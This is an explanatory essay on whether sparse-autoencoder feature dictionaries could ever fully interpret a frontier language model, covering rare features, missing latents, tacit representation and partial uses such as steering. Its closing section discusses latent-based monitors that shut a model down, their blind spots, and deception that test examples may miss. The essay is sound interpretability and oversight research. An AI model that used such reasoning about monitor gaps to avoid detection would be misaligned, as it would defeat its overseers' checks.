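A claim about circuits also requires knowing how features affect one another. A model with 500 million features has about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ pairs of features. Nobody could examine each pair separately, and many computations involve more than two features.

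Most of those pairs can't have separately learned connections. At 16 bits per parameter, 70 billion parameters hold 1.1 trillion bits, which is one bit for every 110,000 pairs. So almost all the pairs must either have no meaningful connection or follow a pattern they share with many others. If researchers could find these patterns, they could describe huge numbers of interactions at once.

Superposition makes complete interpretation harder because overlapping directions create weak connections between unrelated features. Researchers who find a weak connection between a deception feature and some circuit have to work out whether the model uses it or it is only interference. Many weak connections can also add up, so researchers can't ignore every connection below a threshold.

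A single prompt requires much less work because only the active features matter. *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* (Burget, 2024) mentions a rule of thumb that 20 to 100 latents are active at a time in most models. With 100 active features, there are only 4,950 pairs. In a comment on the post, Joseph Bloom cautioned that the true number of active features could be very high. Even 1,000 active features would form only about half a million pairs, which a computer can handle easily.

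So explaining one output may be feasible even if the complete list of features is enormous. The hope that Elhage and colleagues described is harder to fulfil because it concerns all prompts. Fulfilling it would require either a proof that covers every combination of active features or a good reason to think that the prompts examined are representative of the rest.

### Rare features and missing features

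Even if the list of features is finite, critics of enumeration can argue that it will never be complete. According to a commenter on Aizi's post, Anthropic suggested that finding a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary of about a billion latents. This follows if SAEs find the most common features first and feature frequencies follow Zipf's law. Under that law, if the most common feature is active on every token, the billionth most common is active once in a billion tokens.

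Language models probably have many features this rare. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors. These people presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought there might be orders of magnitude more features than their largest dictionary contained.

The SAE also needs enough examples of a feature to learn it. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times in 40 billion tokens of training text. Adding latents wouldn't help if the feature barely appears in the data.

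A commenter suggested choosing an SAE's training text deliberately. He had worked on an SAE trained only on chess games, and all its latents were about chess. Researchers concerned about a particular danger could likewise train an SAE on texts that contain it. This could make rare features much easier to find, but only for dangers researchers have already thought of, not for the unknown problems that a complete list of features was supposed to reveal.

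Aizi asked how likely an SAE is to find an important feature. He took 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed from its dictionary of 1 million latents and found counterparts for 7 of them among those listed from the dictionary of 34 million. For instance, latents for biological weapons appeared in both lists, but the steps for building a nuclear weapon appeared only in the list from the smaller dictionary.

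This is weak evidence that the larger SAE lost those features, because Anthropic published only a selection from each dictionary. One commenter was 80 per cent confident that a search of all 34 million latents would find more matches. In other experiments, SAEs trained with different random seeds learned different latents, which is stronger evidence that a single dictionary is incomplete.

Even a small miss rate would be a problem for a claim about every feature. Suppose that 100 features are relevant to deception, and that a search has an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 100 is only 37 per cent. This result depends on the number of relevant features and the reliability of the search, not on whether the model has 10 million or 10 billion features in total.

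### Are features the right units?

Enumeration also assumes that a list of features, with a meaning for each, would describe everything the model does. There is good evidence that models represent many things as directions, but they may not represent everything this way, and some directions may have no meaning people can understand.

A computer program that repeats a step ten times usually keeps a counter. The counter matters to the computation but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model had directions that worked like this counter, researchers could not interpret them by looking at the texts that activate them, and would have to understand the computation first.

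The meaning of a direction can also depend on where the model uses it. For example, a latent may help a circuit track whether a noun is singular or plural, even though its strongest activations in ordinary text suggest a much more specific role. A list with one description per latent would leave out one of these roles.

A more serious possibility is that the model does something without representing it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess network could make only legal knight moves because many small circuits together produce that behaviour, even though no direction represents the rule. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, but nothing inside them represents reproduction as a goal.

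For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a deep search through possible continuations gave better results for it. Researchers can find the decision in the system, but there may be no single place that records the reasons for it, so even a complete list of features might not show why the system chose that move. If a model pursued a goal in this way, searching for a "goal" feature would find nothing, no matter how many features the dictionary contained.

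These examples show that a system's behaviour can depend on tacit representation, but language models don't contain an explicit tree search like AlphaZero's, and nobody has measured how much of their behaviour depends on tacit representation. A defender of enumeration could reasonably reply that a complete account of the circuits would include such behaviour even if the list of features did not. But most of the work would then be understanding how features interact, and none of the five estimates measures how difficult that is.

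### Long lists can be easy and short lists can be hard

A model with billions of features could still be completely interpreted if most of them fell into families of similar features, such as one for each person or place. Similarly, a telephone directory with 21 billion entries would be easy to understand because every entry has the same form, and we could look up any entry we needed. Researchers would need to understand how each family of features works and then check that its members follow the pattern.

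A small number of features would not guarantee that a model could be completely interpreted. In a layer of width 8,192, the 8,192 activations describe the layer's state exactly, but they are useless for interpretation because most of them don't correspond to anything recognisable. An SAE that described the layer with only 8.5 million latents could have the same problem.

A longer list of features is not always more informative. An SAE with one latent for every token in its training data could reconstruct the activations perfectly, but it would have memorised them and explained nothing. The most useful size may lie somewhere between 8,192 and trillions of latents, and it may depend on the purpose.

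The number of features is poor evidence about whether a frontier model can be completely interpreted. Someone who argues that complete interpretation is infeasible would need to show that the features or their interactions have no shorter description that people or their tools could check. Someone who argues that it is feasible would need reliable ways to find features, test their meanings and account for the part of the activations that latents don't explain. Bits per parameter and the number of directions that fit in a layer can't establish either conclusion.

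### What partial understanding can achieve

Many uses of interpretability don't need a complete list of features. Researchers can show that a model represents a particular danger by finding one feature that represents it and testing that feature's effects, even if they miss a million other features.

Changing a model's behaviour may also take few features. One commenter on Aizi's post thought dictionaries a thousand times wider than the layer were usually unnecessary. He argued that researchers who want to give a model positive personality traits need to separate only the features for those traits. Experimenters made the bridge-obsessed version of Claude with a latent whose label was wrong for most of its activations. This worked because they held the latent at a level where the label was right.

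Monitoring is more demanding. Aizi considered a system that shuts a model down whenever its "code error" latent is too active. Since the latent also responds to many things that aren't errors, a low threshold would cause constant false alarms, and a high one would let some errors through. But engineers can measure both error rates on examples of correct and faulty code and decide whether the monitor is good enough. They don't need to know how many features the model has.

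The same approach works for other dangers that researchers can describe and find examples of. It can't establish that a model will never deceive anyone, because the test examples may not include the kind of deception that matters. A claim that strong would still require something like the complete account that Elhage and colleagues hoped for, or some other kind of proof.
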